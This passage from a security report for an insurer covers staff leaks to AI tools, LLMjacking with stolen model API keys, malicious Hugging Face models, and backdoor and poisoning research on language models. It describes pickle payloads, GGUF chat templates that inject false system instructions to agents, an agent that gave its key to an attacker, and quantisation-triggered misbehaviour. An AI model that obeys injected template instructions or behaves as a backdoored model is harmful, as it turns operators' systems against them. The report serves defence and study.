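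Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala whether the reporting was accurate, which documents he had uploaded, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them. Later that month, Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that he had moved to another post at DHS and that a senior official there had praised his record.

By these accounts, the documents reached a public service even though the agency had a ban and working alarms. Permission to use the tool did not settle which documents could be entered into it. The insurer would face the same problem if it gave a senior manager an exception without saying what the exception covered.

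### Who measured what

Almost all the figures on staff misuse come from companies that sell products to address it. Netskope, which sells software for inspecting web and cloud traffic, counted activity among its customers. Harmonic Security counted prompts in the browsers of customers who use its monitoring product. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines breach records with data from data loss prevention (DLP) systems. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by DTEX, relied on interviews. The security company BlackFog commissioned a survey of security leaders, reported in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026).

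| Source | Sample | Main results | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | Customers' traffic, October 2024 to October 2025 | 223 AI policy violations a month; 47% of AI users on personal accounts | Sells traffic inspection and DLP |
| Harmonic Security | 22.4 million prompts and uploads from US and UK customers, 2025 | 579,113 sensitive exposures, 16.9% of them through free personal accounts | Sells AI monitoring |
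| Akamai | LayerX customers' browsers | 47% of AI conversations under personal identities | Owns LayerX |
| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches, plus 858,440 DLP events involving AI tools | 67% of AI users on non-corporate accounts; privilege misuse in 3% of breaches | Sells security services |
| Ponemon Institute | 8,750 interviews at 354 organisations, all with a material insider event | Negligence caused 53% of insider incidents | Sponsor sells insider monitoring |
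| Mitchell, on BlackFog's survey | 400 security decision-makers at UK and US companies with over 500 staff | 47% had seen sensitive data exposed through AI; 77% of those named an approved tool | BlackFog sells protection against data theft |

The three 47% figures are unrelated. Netskope's is a share of people, Akamai's is a share of conversations, and BlackFog's is a share of security leaders.

### Why the figures disagree

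Estimates of personal account use differ partly because their denominators differ. A person who uses a personal account once a month counts fully in Netskope's figure but adds very little to Akamai's. Harmonic Security counts only exposures of sensitive data, and it can identify the type of account for just five providers. Its customers had also chosen to monitor AI use, and that monitoring may discourage staff from pasting secrets into personal accounts.

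Verizon and Netskope both count people, but Verizon found that 67% of AI users used personal accounts, while Netskope found 47%. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the share among Netskope's customers fell from 78% to 47% in a single year. Over the same year, the share using company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. About 9% used both by the end, so roughly 38% of AI users had only personal accounts.

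Even the share of employees who use AI is uncertain. Monthly use is 15% in Netskope's data and 30% in LayerX's, while Verizon classed 45% of employees as regular users. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes a passage from Verizon's report that describes this 45% as using AI "authorized or not". Verizon's press release for the same report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes them as using "unapproved" AI, and so presents a figure for all regular AI use as one for shadow AI.

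Netskope reports 223 violations a month at the average organisation, but this figure must be a median. The top quarter of organisations average 2,100 a month, which alone would put the mean above 500. Organisations in the top quarter therefore average about ten times as many violations as a typical organisation.

Netskope also reports that violations doubled in a year while prompts rose sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. It warns that the true number of violations is higher because half of organisations have no enforceable data policy for AI apps. Companies without such policies would have missed violations in both years, so undercounting alone doesn't explain the falling rate. The rate may have fallen because newer users ask about less sensitive things.

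The units that security companies count can differ enormously. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reported that Zscaler had found over 410 million DLP violations involving ChatGPT in 2025, about 700 times Harmonic Security's count of exposures across all tools. Zscaler had a far larger base, 989 billion transactions in its cloud, and one conversation may generate many transactions. The two companies' reports also rank tools differently. Grammarly accounted for 38% of the data transfers in Zscaler's report, while all writing assistants together made up 0.6% of the risk in Harmonic Security's.

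Harmonic Security's report is also inconsistent about the share of exposures involving code, legal documents and financial data. It gives 74.5% in one place and 82% in another, and the share calculated from its counts is 85%.

Ponemon Institute's 53% is a share of incidents at companies that had already had at least one, so it doesn't measure how common such incidents are. The institute counts failing to install updates as negligence, and it counts outsiders with stolen credentials, who caused 20% of incidents, as insiders. Infosecurity Magazine described the cost of negligence as "driven by shadow AI". That link comes mainly from DTEX, whose investigators examined it at Ponemon Institute's request. Ponemon Institute's summary gives other examples of negligence, such as unsecured devices and ignored data policies.

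Verizon's 3% figure for privilege misuse is much smaller, but it is a share of all breaches, most of which outsiders commit. The line between careless and malicious is also unclear. According to Kiteworks, convenience motivated 60% of Verizon's malicious-insider breaches, and the standard example is someone who emails company data home to keep working. Ponemon Institute might well classify the same person as negligent.

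Of the companies in BlackFog's survey that had exposed sensitive data through AI, 77% named an approved tool, which is 36% of everyone surveyed. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too* (Coker, 2026) presents the 77% as a share of incidents, but a company that named an approved tool may also have had exposures through unapproved ones. Security leaders also see approved tools more clearly, and only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI. When BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees, 49% said they used tools their employer had not approved.

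These sources all report that ordinary staff often send sensitive data to AI tools, usually to get work done, and that approving a tool does not stop them. They don't support a single rate of misuse. Nearly all of them count pasting and uploading, so they provide very little evidence of how often employees exploit overshared files or administrators read prompts they shouldn't.

### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

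Suppose the insurer installs software that reads every prompt and flags 95% of bad ones and 1% of harmless ones. These rates are illustrative and were not measured in a real product. The usefulness of the alerts also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all prompts that are bad.

The typical organisation in Netskope's data sends 18,000 prompts a month and records 223 violations, or about one for every 80 prompts. Malicious prompts are presumably much rarer, so the second column assumes one in 10,000.

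| | Policy violations | Malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a month | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Bad prompts | 223 | 1.8 |
| Bad prompts caught (95%) | 212 | 1.7 |
| Harmless prompts flagged (1%) | 178 | 180 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 54% | 0.9% |

The share of alerts that are real is the number of bad prompts caught divided by all alerts, which for violations is 212 / (212 + 178), or 54%. The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the share is far lower for malice because harmless prompts outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one. Wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless prompts therefore produces far more false alerts than real ones. An investigator would have to read about 106 alerts to find one malicious prompt.

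The violation column is rough because the calculation treats the 223 violations that Netskope's customers detected as the true total. The two figures may also come from different companies. At a company with 2,100 violations in 70,000 prompts, near the top of Netskope's range, 75% of alerts would be real.

Catching a larger share of malicious prompts would hardly help, because the detector already catches 95%. To make half the alerts real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Another option is to require a second, independent sign, such as unusual downloads by the same person. If the second sign had the same error rates as the detector, 47% of cases with both signs would be real, but about one malicious case in ten would be missed. In practice, the signs are seldom fully independent, since a legitimate urgent project can cause both.

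A detector whose alerts are right 54% of the time can be good enough to send automatic reminders to remove a claimant's name, because a mistaken reminder is only a small nuisance. It would be unfair to open a disciplinary case because of an alert with a 1% chance of being right.

### Bans and approved tools

An employer can ban outside AI tools or supply an approved one under enterprise terms. These terms usually include a promise not to train models on customers' prompts, and they let the employer manage accounts and records.

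Netskope makes the best case for blocking. It reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps. While the number of apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600, the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. This suggests that blocking limits the spread of unfamiliar tools on company systems, but it doesn't show that blocking reduces the amount of sensitive data leaving, because staff may send more through the remaining apps. Netskope sells blocking tools, but it recommends blocking an app completely only if it is unsafe or has no business use.

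Harmonic Security, which sells monitoring as an alternative to blocking, argues that blocking fails because new tools keep appearing and staff switch to personal devices. Its data come from company browsers, so they cannot show how much use moves to phones. It describes an organisation that supplied one approved coding assistant, put credential detection on all its coding tools, and saw exposed credentials fall to zero. This is weak evidence because it comes from one unnamed customer that made both changes at once.

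Other reports suggest that people evade bans. *Shadow AI Tied to $19.5M Insider Risk Explosion* (Quinn) reports that when employers in DTEX's research restricted ChatGPT, its users moved to Gemini, Perplexity or AI browsers. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. Neither finding shows how many people would have used the tools without a ban. Verizon's figures do not compare companies that ban AI with companies that allow it, so Kiteworks overstates the evidence when it says they prove that prohibition has failed.

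Clear rules may reduce this kind of misuse. Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, reported on a survey of 209 security professionals by the publisher O'Reilly. Among respondents at companies with a comprehensive AI policy, 17% described the sharing of sensitive data with unapproved tools as widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy and about the same share at companies with none. Companies that write thorough policies may also train staff better and buy better tools, so the policies may not explain the whole difference.

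The move to managed accounts among Netskope's customers is encouraging, but violations doubled over the same period, and most of BlackFog's affected companies named an approved tool. Enterprise terms change who controls the data after an employee pastes it and what the provider may do with it, but they do not reduce how much employees paste. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly doubts that providers will keep their promises not to train on customers' data because they want more data, though he cites no documented case of a provider breaking such a promise.

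The insurer would do best to combine the two approaches by supplying a capable assistant, naming the kinds of data that may go into it, and allowing only a short list of other AI services on work devices. Listing the allowed services also avoids the problem Harmonic Security raises, that nobody can keep a list of hundreds of blocked tools up to date.

### Monitoring and privacy

The insurer could also monitor prompts, but the evidence that this helps is indirect. Ponemon Institute estimates that software that analyses users' behaviour saves companies an average of $5.1 million in insider costs. That figure comes from interviews at companies with past incidents, and the study's sponsor sells such software. The study also does not isolate the effect of monitoring prompts.

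Prompts can reveal more about a person than file transfer records do. Someone might ask an assistant how to reply to a hostile manager or explain a medical absence. Software in the browser may also capture what employees type into personal accounts during a break. In the illustrative example, reviewers looking for malicious prompts would open about 180 harmless ones every month to find fewer than two malicious ones.

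European employers also face legal limits on monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his messages and dismissed him. The court found that Romanian judges had not properly checked whether the company warned him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring. The case concerned a messaging service, but the same question arises when an employer reads prompts.

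The insurer can reduce the intrusion by having software warn the employee before she sends the prompt, without telling anyone else. Reviewers can start with only the flagged passage and open the whole conversation if a second sign of trouble justifies it. Staff should know what the software collects and how long the company keeps it.

A company that stores every prompt to catch dishonest employees also gives its administrators a detailed record of everyone else's prompts. The insurer should therefore log each time someone opens these records and have somebody outside the monitoring team check that log.

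## Stolen access to paid model services

A thief who copies the key from the insurer's model gateway can run models on the insurer's account without touching the claims assistant. This attack, called LLMjacking, doesn't require a flaw in the model or the cloud platform. Because the key is valid, the platform treats the thief's requests as if they came from the insurer's own software and bills the insurer for every token.

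### From a leaked key to a resold subscription

The theft usually starts with an exposed credential. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with its incident response business Mandiant, draws on cases from that year. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) recounts that thieves in those cases collected corporate keys from public code repositories and used a misconfigured service account key. They also ran a fake sign-up portal that tricked people into pasting in a live access token, which let the thieves bypass both the password and multi-factor sign-in. Other keys come from compromised gateways, such as the LiteLLM servers where Microsoft (2026) found malicious code collecting model providers' keys.

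METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, described its own loss in unusual detail. One of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google sign-in page. A fault in the AI-written application silently turned off the sign-in check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for the key, and the agent provided it.

If a company runs a downloaded model on a server that doesn't require credentials, anyone who finds the server's address can use the model without stealing a key, and the company pays for the machine time.

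The thief then checks how useful the access is. In May 2024 Sysdig, the cloud security company that coined the term LLMjacking, found a tool that tested stolen credentials against ten AI services. The tool ran no real prompts, because an error message can be enough to show whether a key has access. The thieves also checked whether the victim had prompt logging turned on.

Resellers sell the access by putting many stolen keys behind a proxy, a server that forwards customers' requests to the real model services, so customers never see the keys. Google calls these resellers "LLM Mixers". *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they are often separate from the people who break in. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research and incident response team, calls the same services "transfer stations" and has seen one add exposed credentials to its pool within minutes.

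Resellers offer stolen access at large discounts. Duggan's *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026) reports that a reseller named Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate equivalent. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90% in some cases. Many buyers are developers who want cheap models or live where the provider doesn't sell them, and some may not know that the access is stolen. Unit 42 warns that resellers can read buyers' prompts and secretly substitute a weaker model.

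The victim may learn of the theft only when the bill arrives. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover the money.

### Why the calls look legitimate

A single model call made with stolen credentials may contain nothing suspicious. Red Sky Alliance reposted a case from the security company Fortinet in which an intruder used a leaked administrator key to create a new user and subscribe the account to several models. The intruder's subsequent calls were indistinguishable from legitimate use.

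The pattern across many calls is more informative than any single call. Shivam (2026), reporting on research by the security company CrowdStrike, lists unusual models, unfamiliar regions and sudden volume as warning signs. Other signs can appear before any large charge, such as a burst of tiny or failed requests, a new access key, or a model service switched on without approval. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Google advises companies to treat such an unapproved activation as a critical security incident.

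Stolen access should be easier for the insurer to detect than misuse by its own staff. Employees' requests vary widely, but the gateway calls one or two models from one network in one Region, so almost any departure from that pattern is worth investigating. The insurer can also refuse calls to the model service from outside its own network, which makes a copied key useless elsewhere. Neither measure helps if the thief sends requests through the gateway, because they then come from the expected network and identity.

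A sudden rise in usage is a poor sign of theft at an organisation whose normal usage is already heavy and erratic. A thief used a key stolen from METR for three weeks. METR's staff were used to very large test runs and spurious error messages, and not all of them could see on the dashboard which requests the provider was rejecting for exceeding limits. The model developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have prompted questions.

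Account activity with no matching sign-in can be a sign of a stolen session. *LLMjacking* (2026), by the incident response firm Blackpanda, describes a Singapore logistics group whose cloud team found access keys and a large virtual machine that nobody had requested. The activity ran under an employee's identity, but the logs contained no matching sign-in. Blackpanda concluded that the intruder had reused a live session, probably stolen by malware on the employee's device. Changing the password alone would not have ended that session. The credential had been for sale on a criminal marketplace for a month.

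### From estimates to bills

Sysdig's first report calculated a worst-case cost of over $46,000 a day, though no victim had paid that amount. Its follow-up, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), raised the estimate to over $100,000 for newer models and reported a tenfold rise in requests during July 2024. Two bursts accounted for 76,000 of the roughly 85,000 requests recorded, so the rise is better evidence of how fast a thief can run up charges than of how many thieves there were.

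Sysdig also read the thieves' prompts. About 95% were role-play, much of it sexual, and one user appeared to be a student in Russia working on a university project about chatbots. Sysdig could read prompts only where the thief had left logging on, so its sample probably under-represents careful thieves.

In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers in a civil lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that the group gathered customers' exposed credentials from public sources, used them to access OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

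Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, studied exposed servers instead of stolen keys. Their employer, Pillar Security, set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that record whoever attacks them. The decoys captured 35,000 sessions over about 36 days, an average of 972 a day. Cohen and Fogel linked some of this traffic to a marketplace called silver.inc, which typically tested a server two to eight hours after public scanning. The traffic shows that attackers soon find unprotected model servers, but it does not measure thefts from real companies, and by late January 60% of it belonged to a separate campaign that was looking for connected tools and data.

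By 2026 victims were reporting actual charges. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a three-person firm in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month on AI. A compromised key cost it about $82,314 in two days, or about 38 years of its normal spending. As of March, Google had not reduced the bill. KPMG adds that a default setting had let old Google keys that were already public access Gemini, Google's model, so a key can become valuable to thieves without its owner changing anything.

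METR's stolen usage was worth about $600,000, or $29,000 a day. Google's cases were larger, with charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, on several continents. In multiple incidents the company had never activated the AI service behind the charges, so the insurer would have to monitor even its cloud accounts that run no AI.

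These figures don't show how common the crime is or what it typically costs. Duggan points out that Google didn't give the number of incidents or victims or the total loss, so its figures come from selected large cases. Unit 42 and Okta describe a loss of nearly $1 million in very similar words, and may well be describing the same incident. All of these companies sell security products or services.

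### What a stolen key can cost

The most a thief can spend depends on the quota, which is the number of tokens the provider lets an account process each minute:

Maximum cost = tokens per minute × price per token × minutes × number of Regions

Sysdig based its 2024 estimate of $46,080 a day on a quota of 500,000 tokens a minute for Anthropic's Claude 2 in each of four Regions. It averaged the prices of $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens to get $0.016, or $8 a minute in each Region. This average assumes equal amounts of input and output. If nine-tenths of the tokens were input, the same quota would cost $27,648 a day.

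The formula can also be used to check claims. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* suggests that costs can reach six figures in six minutes. At $10 per million tokens, that would take about 1.7 billion tokens a minute. None of Google's published cases comes near this rate. Even if Jet Night's nearly $1 million bill had come entirely from the 500,000 calls it made in under eight hours, the rate of spending would have been about an eighth as high.

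Suppose a thief steals a credential that can use a model priced at $10 per million tokens, with a quota of one million tokens a minute in each of four Regions. The insurer notices after three days. These numbers are illustrative, since prices and quotas vary by model and account. Each later row of the table makes one change to the first row.

| Limit in force | Calculation | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
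| Provider's quota only | $10 × 4,320 minutes × 4 Regions | $172,800 |
| One Region allowed | $10 × 4,320 × 1 | $43,200 |
| Quota cut to 100,000 tokens a minute | $1 × 4,320 × 4 | $17,280 |
| Only a model at $1 per million tokens allowed | $1 × 4,320 × 4 | $17,280 |
| Credential expires after an hour | $10 × 60 × 4 | $2,400 |
| Spending cap of $500 a day | $500 × 3 | $1,500 |

The lower quota need not slow the handlers down. If the insurer sends 18,000 prompts a month, which is typical of Netskope's customers, and each uses 5,000 tokens, it uses 90 million tokens a month. The original quota in a single Region would let a thief use that many in 90 minutes. The insurer's own use averages fewer than 10,000 tokens a minute over working hours, so the reduced quota leaves plenty of room for busy periods. Its normal bill would be about $900 a month, so a cap of $500 a day would rarely affect normal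 use.

A spending cap must block requests, because a budget alert only notifies someone and a thief can spend a great deal overnight. Spending can still exceed the cap if the provider adds up charges with a delay. Some services don't offer caps. METR, for example, could not set a spending limit on the kind of key it lost. Where a cap exists, the stolen identity must not be able to change it. Unit 42 reports that thieves with privileged developer accounts can remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts.

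Short-lived credentials have a similar weakness. The $2,400 figure holds only if the thief cannot get another credential when the first expires. Someone who controls the server that receives new credentials can keep collecting them, and someone with an administrator's identity can create them. TechRadar describes a thief in Google's report who repeatedly created and deleted service accounts to get around rate limits. Expiry works best against a key that has leaked into old code or a log, because the key will probably have expired by the time anyone finds it. Morin (2026) recommends in *LLMjacking* combining shorter lifetimes with narrower permissions and continuous monitoring.

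Leaving unused models switched off gives little protection by itself. Sysdig saw thieves switch on models that the victim had not enabled, and it warned against treating activation as a security measure. The insurer needs an organisation-level rule that blocks every model except the ones it uses. A stolen project credential can't change a rule set at that level, and the rule also protects projects that don't use AI.

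### Harms beyond the bill

The thief's activity appears in the provider's records as the insurer's. Storm-2139's customers allegedly made abusive images using stolen access. TechRadar reports that one thief in Google's cases used a victim's access to run AI agents and a hidden program that got instructions from a model and carried them out on its host machine. The insurer might have to convince the provider or the police that someone else was responsible, and the provider might suspend the insurer's account in the meantime.

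The insurer's prompt log would be its best evidence of what the thief did, but Sysdig found thieves turning such logs off. AWS's separate audit trail still records the calls, though not their contents. An alert on any change to prompt logging is therefore valuable and costs little, and the insurer should send it to people outside the affected account.

A thief who uses up the quota can also stop the claims assistant from working. A spending cap creates the same problem, because the handlers lose access too once the thief reaches it. Separate keys and caps for each application would limit the interruption to one application, although applications in the same account may still share a quota.

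The thief's access to claimants' data depends on what was stolen. With a key that can only call a model, the thief would still need another way into the document store or the prompt log. A cloud identity may have permission to read both. David reports that the intruders in Google's cases searched code, logs and databases for more credentials. Exposed servers can be worse, because they may hold conversation histories or connect directly to files and databases. Cohen and Fogel saw attackers looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools and data.

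The theft can also be limited to computing power. METR found no sign that its attacker had reached sensitive information, and Blackpanda found no evidence that data had left the logistics group. The logistics group's intruder used a stolen identity that had administrator rights in the development environment but could only view resources and billing in production. The intruder tried to create another large machine and change access rules in production, but the platform blocked every attempt.

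## Hosted and downloaded models that carry hidden code or hidden behaviour

A company that runs a downloaded model avoids the per-token charges that LLMjackers run up, but it has to trust whoever made the files. Suppose the insurer gets a model from Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can publish models and datasets, and runs it on rented machines. The download might contain malicious code that runs on the insurer's server, which a scanner or reviewer can look for. Even without malicious code, the model might do harm because somebody trained it to misbehave, and a scanner or reviewer can't look for that in the weights.

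### Files that run code when a program loads them

A model on Hugging Face comes as a repository, which is a folder with a version history. Besides the weights, it usually holds a configuration file and a chat template, and sometimes Python code.

Many weight files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. Researchers like it because it can save almost anything, including a half-trained model and its settings. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call any Python function, including one that starts another program. Python runs these instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker's code can run before anyone queries the model.

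halaali198 (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, described a repository that posed as the language model Qwen2. It held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. In three days it had 108 downloads, and every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet run. A real language model takes up at least hundreds of megabytes, so a check of the file size would have exposed this one. Cloud services are exposed to pickle files too. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* concerns hijacked model uploads on Google's Vertex AI that let an attacker run code across customer boundaries.

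Safer ways of loading weights remove most of this danger. Since version 2.6, the widely used library PyTorch has by default loaded only the weights in a pickle file and refused other instructions. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only numbers and a description of their layout, so the file has no instructions for the loading program to follow.

Safetensors does not protect against code stored beside the weights. A new model design may need Python code that the standard loading library, Transformers, does not yet include. The publisher can put this code in the repository and give its location in the configuration file. The library runs it only if the user turns on a setting named trust_remote_code, which amounts to running a stranger's program. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three bugs that bypassed a similar safeguard in Diffusers,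 another Hugging Face library, and let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an attack that combined custom loading code, two pickle files and a chat template. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent probably built and uploaded the fake model used in the attack. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own API key and database password. Five hours later the same account published a second fake model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it.

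The code looked for passwords in the server's settings and for the server's service account token. It sent what it found to a repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that let the server reach Hugging Face would probably have let the stolen data out. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing such servers to download from the site but not to write to it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victims. Only two of the 13 were fake models, and the others were tests and places to put stolen data.

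Some attackers ask the victim to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied a genuine OpenAI release and included a malicious loading script. On Windows machines, the script downloaded and ran software that steals passwords. The repository was among the top trending on Hugging Face and showed over 200,000 downloads. Claw Times reports that the attacker may have inflated that number and that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automated. The insurer should therefore not treat popularity as evidence of safety.

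### Chat templates in GGUF files

GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers. It usually holds quantised weights, which use fewer bits per number to save memory. The file also contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the format used in the model's training. This format differs between models, so each needs its own template.

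The template runs on every prompt, and its author can make it add text that the user never sees. Most loading software runs the template in a restricted environment that keeps it from reaching the operating system, but some servers do not. Even in a restricted environment, a malicious template can give the model instructions, which the model may be able to act on with tools.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

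One account, Mir2k, published two models with a Windows program attached after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so it ignored the extra data and the models worked normally. The models' templates were clean until 26 November, when the account replaced them with versions containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied that command into Windows would unpack and start the hidden program, which steals passwords and gives an attacker remote control. The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file, because it requires the listed weights to fill the file exactly.

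The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack would work only if the agent had permission to run commands.

The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement, because the number of infected machines could be far below 2,428. He notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person may download a model several times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that loading these files does nothing by itself, and that anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that activates it.

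Malicious models of this type also seem to be rare. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 was malicious. That rate is a minimum, because Düzgün's software finds only the tricks it looks for. All five were "uncensored" models, whose makers have removed the safety training. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 such models on the site in July. An insurer has little reason to use an uncensored model, and banning them would have kept out all five.

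Reviewers can read templates, unlike model weights. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, tested template attacks on 18 models and argues that anyone who reads a malicious template can spot the added conditions. It says companies don't yet treat templates as code. Among more than 180,000 quantised models, it counted only about 2,600 with distinct templates, so a customer can often compare a template with the original publisher's. The comparison should use the downloaded file, because Pillar Security found in earlier research that an attacker can make the website display a clean template while the download contains a different one.

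### Names that strangers can take over

Software usually identifies a Hugging Face model by its account name and model name. In 2025 Unit 42 showed that someone else can take over these names, a problem it calls Model Namespace Reuse. When an organisation deletes its account, the account name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it, create a model with the old name and upload different files. Any program that still requests the old name receives the new owner's files without an error.

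The problem can also arise when a model changes owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has to update their code. If the old account later disappears and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect, according to Anvilogic, a security company that summarised the research. SC Media says victims are less likely to notice the substitution because the model never stops being available.

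Cloud providers are exposed to this problem because their model catalogues include models from Hugging Face. SecurityWeek reports that Unit 42 found a model in Vertex AI's catalogue that Google listed as verified, although its author's Hugging Face account no longer existed. The researchers registered the account name and uploaded a model containing their own code. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, the code gave them access to the environment that ran the model. They demonstrated the same attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have deleted their accounts.

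These demonstrations by researchers show that a model's listing in a cloud provider's catalogue did not guarantee that the provider had examined the files a customer would receive. They do not show how often criminals use the method.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

The trigger for a backdoor may be a phrase, a name or a style of formatting. Let M be the model as it would have been without tampering, M* the backdoored model, x an ordinary input, and x + t the same input with the trigger added. A successful backdoor meets two conditions:

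- M*(x) ≈ M(x), so the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs.
- M*(x + t) falls in a set of outputs that the attacker chose, with high probability.

The first condition makes backdoors hard to find, because a company normally judges a model by its behaviour on ordinary inputs. If each test prompt has a probability p of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of n prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. If the insurer sends 18,000 prompts a month, the chance that the trigger appears by accident within a year is only about 19%. An attacker can also choose a phrase that nobody would type by accident.

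Converting a model's weights can also trigger hidden behaviour. *Mind the Gap* describes models that behave well at full precision but misbehave when quantised to GGUF. Quantising rounds every weight slightly, and the attacker trains the model so that this rounding brings out the hidden behaviour. Across three models and nine GGUF types, the researchers reported differences of up to 88.7 percentage points in how often the full-precision and quantised versions wrote insecure code. The insurer should therefore test the exact file it will run, because tests on the original are weak evidence of how a quantised copy will behave.

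### How many documents a backdoor needs

Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding their own examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. Model makers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and the team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to their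 training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no clear difference.

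The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up roughly 0.00016% of its data. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, as one earlier study assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. A claimant who knew the trigger could still put it in a letter and make the assistant's answer useless, which would be a nuisance for the insurer. But producing gibberish is much simpler than approving one repair firm's invoices while appearing careful, and the study does not show how many documents a complex behaviour would need.

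The study by Souly and colleagues also does not show that such a backdoor would survive until customers use the model. After this first stage of training, companies train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the study did not test whether the backdoor persists through that stage. In a separate experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Souly and colleagues also assumed that the attacker's documents would get into the training data and past any filters. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) describes the finding as a way to "backdoor any LLM", which goes well beyond the actual result, that models of up to 13 billion parameters could be made to produce gibberish.

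The study's fine-tuning experiments, in which an existing model is trained further on a company's own examples, are the most relevant to the insurer. Here the researchers implanted a more harmful behaviour, obeying dangerous requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A customer can therefore poison a hosted model by accident if the customer's own training examples have been poisoned.

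### When clean data makes poison stronger

A company might check a supplier's training examples by fine-tuning a small model on them and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss a backdoor that appears once the company adds its own clean data.

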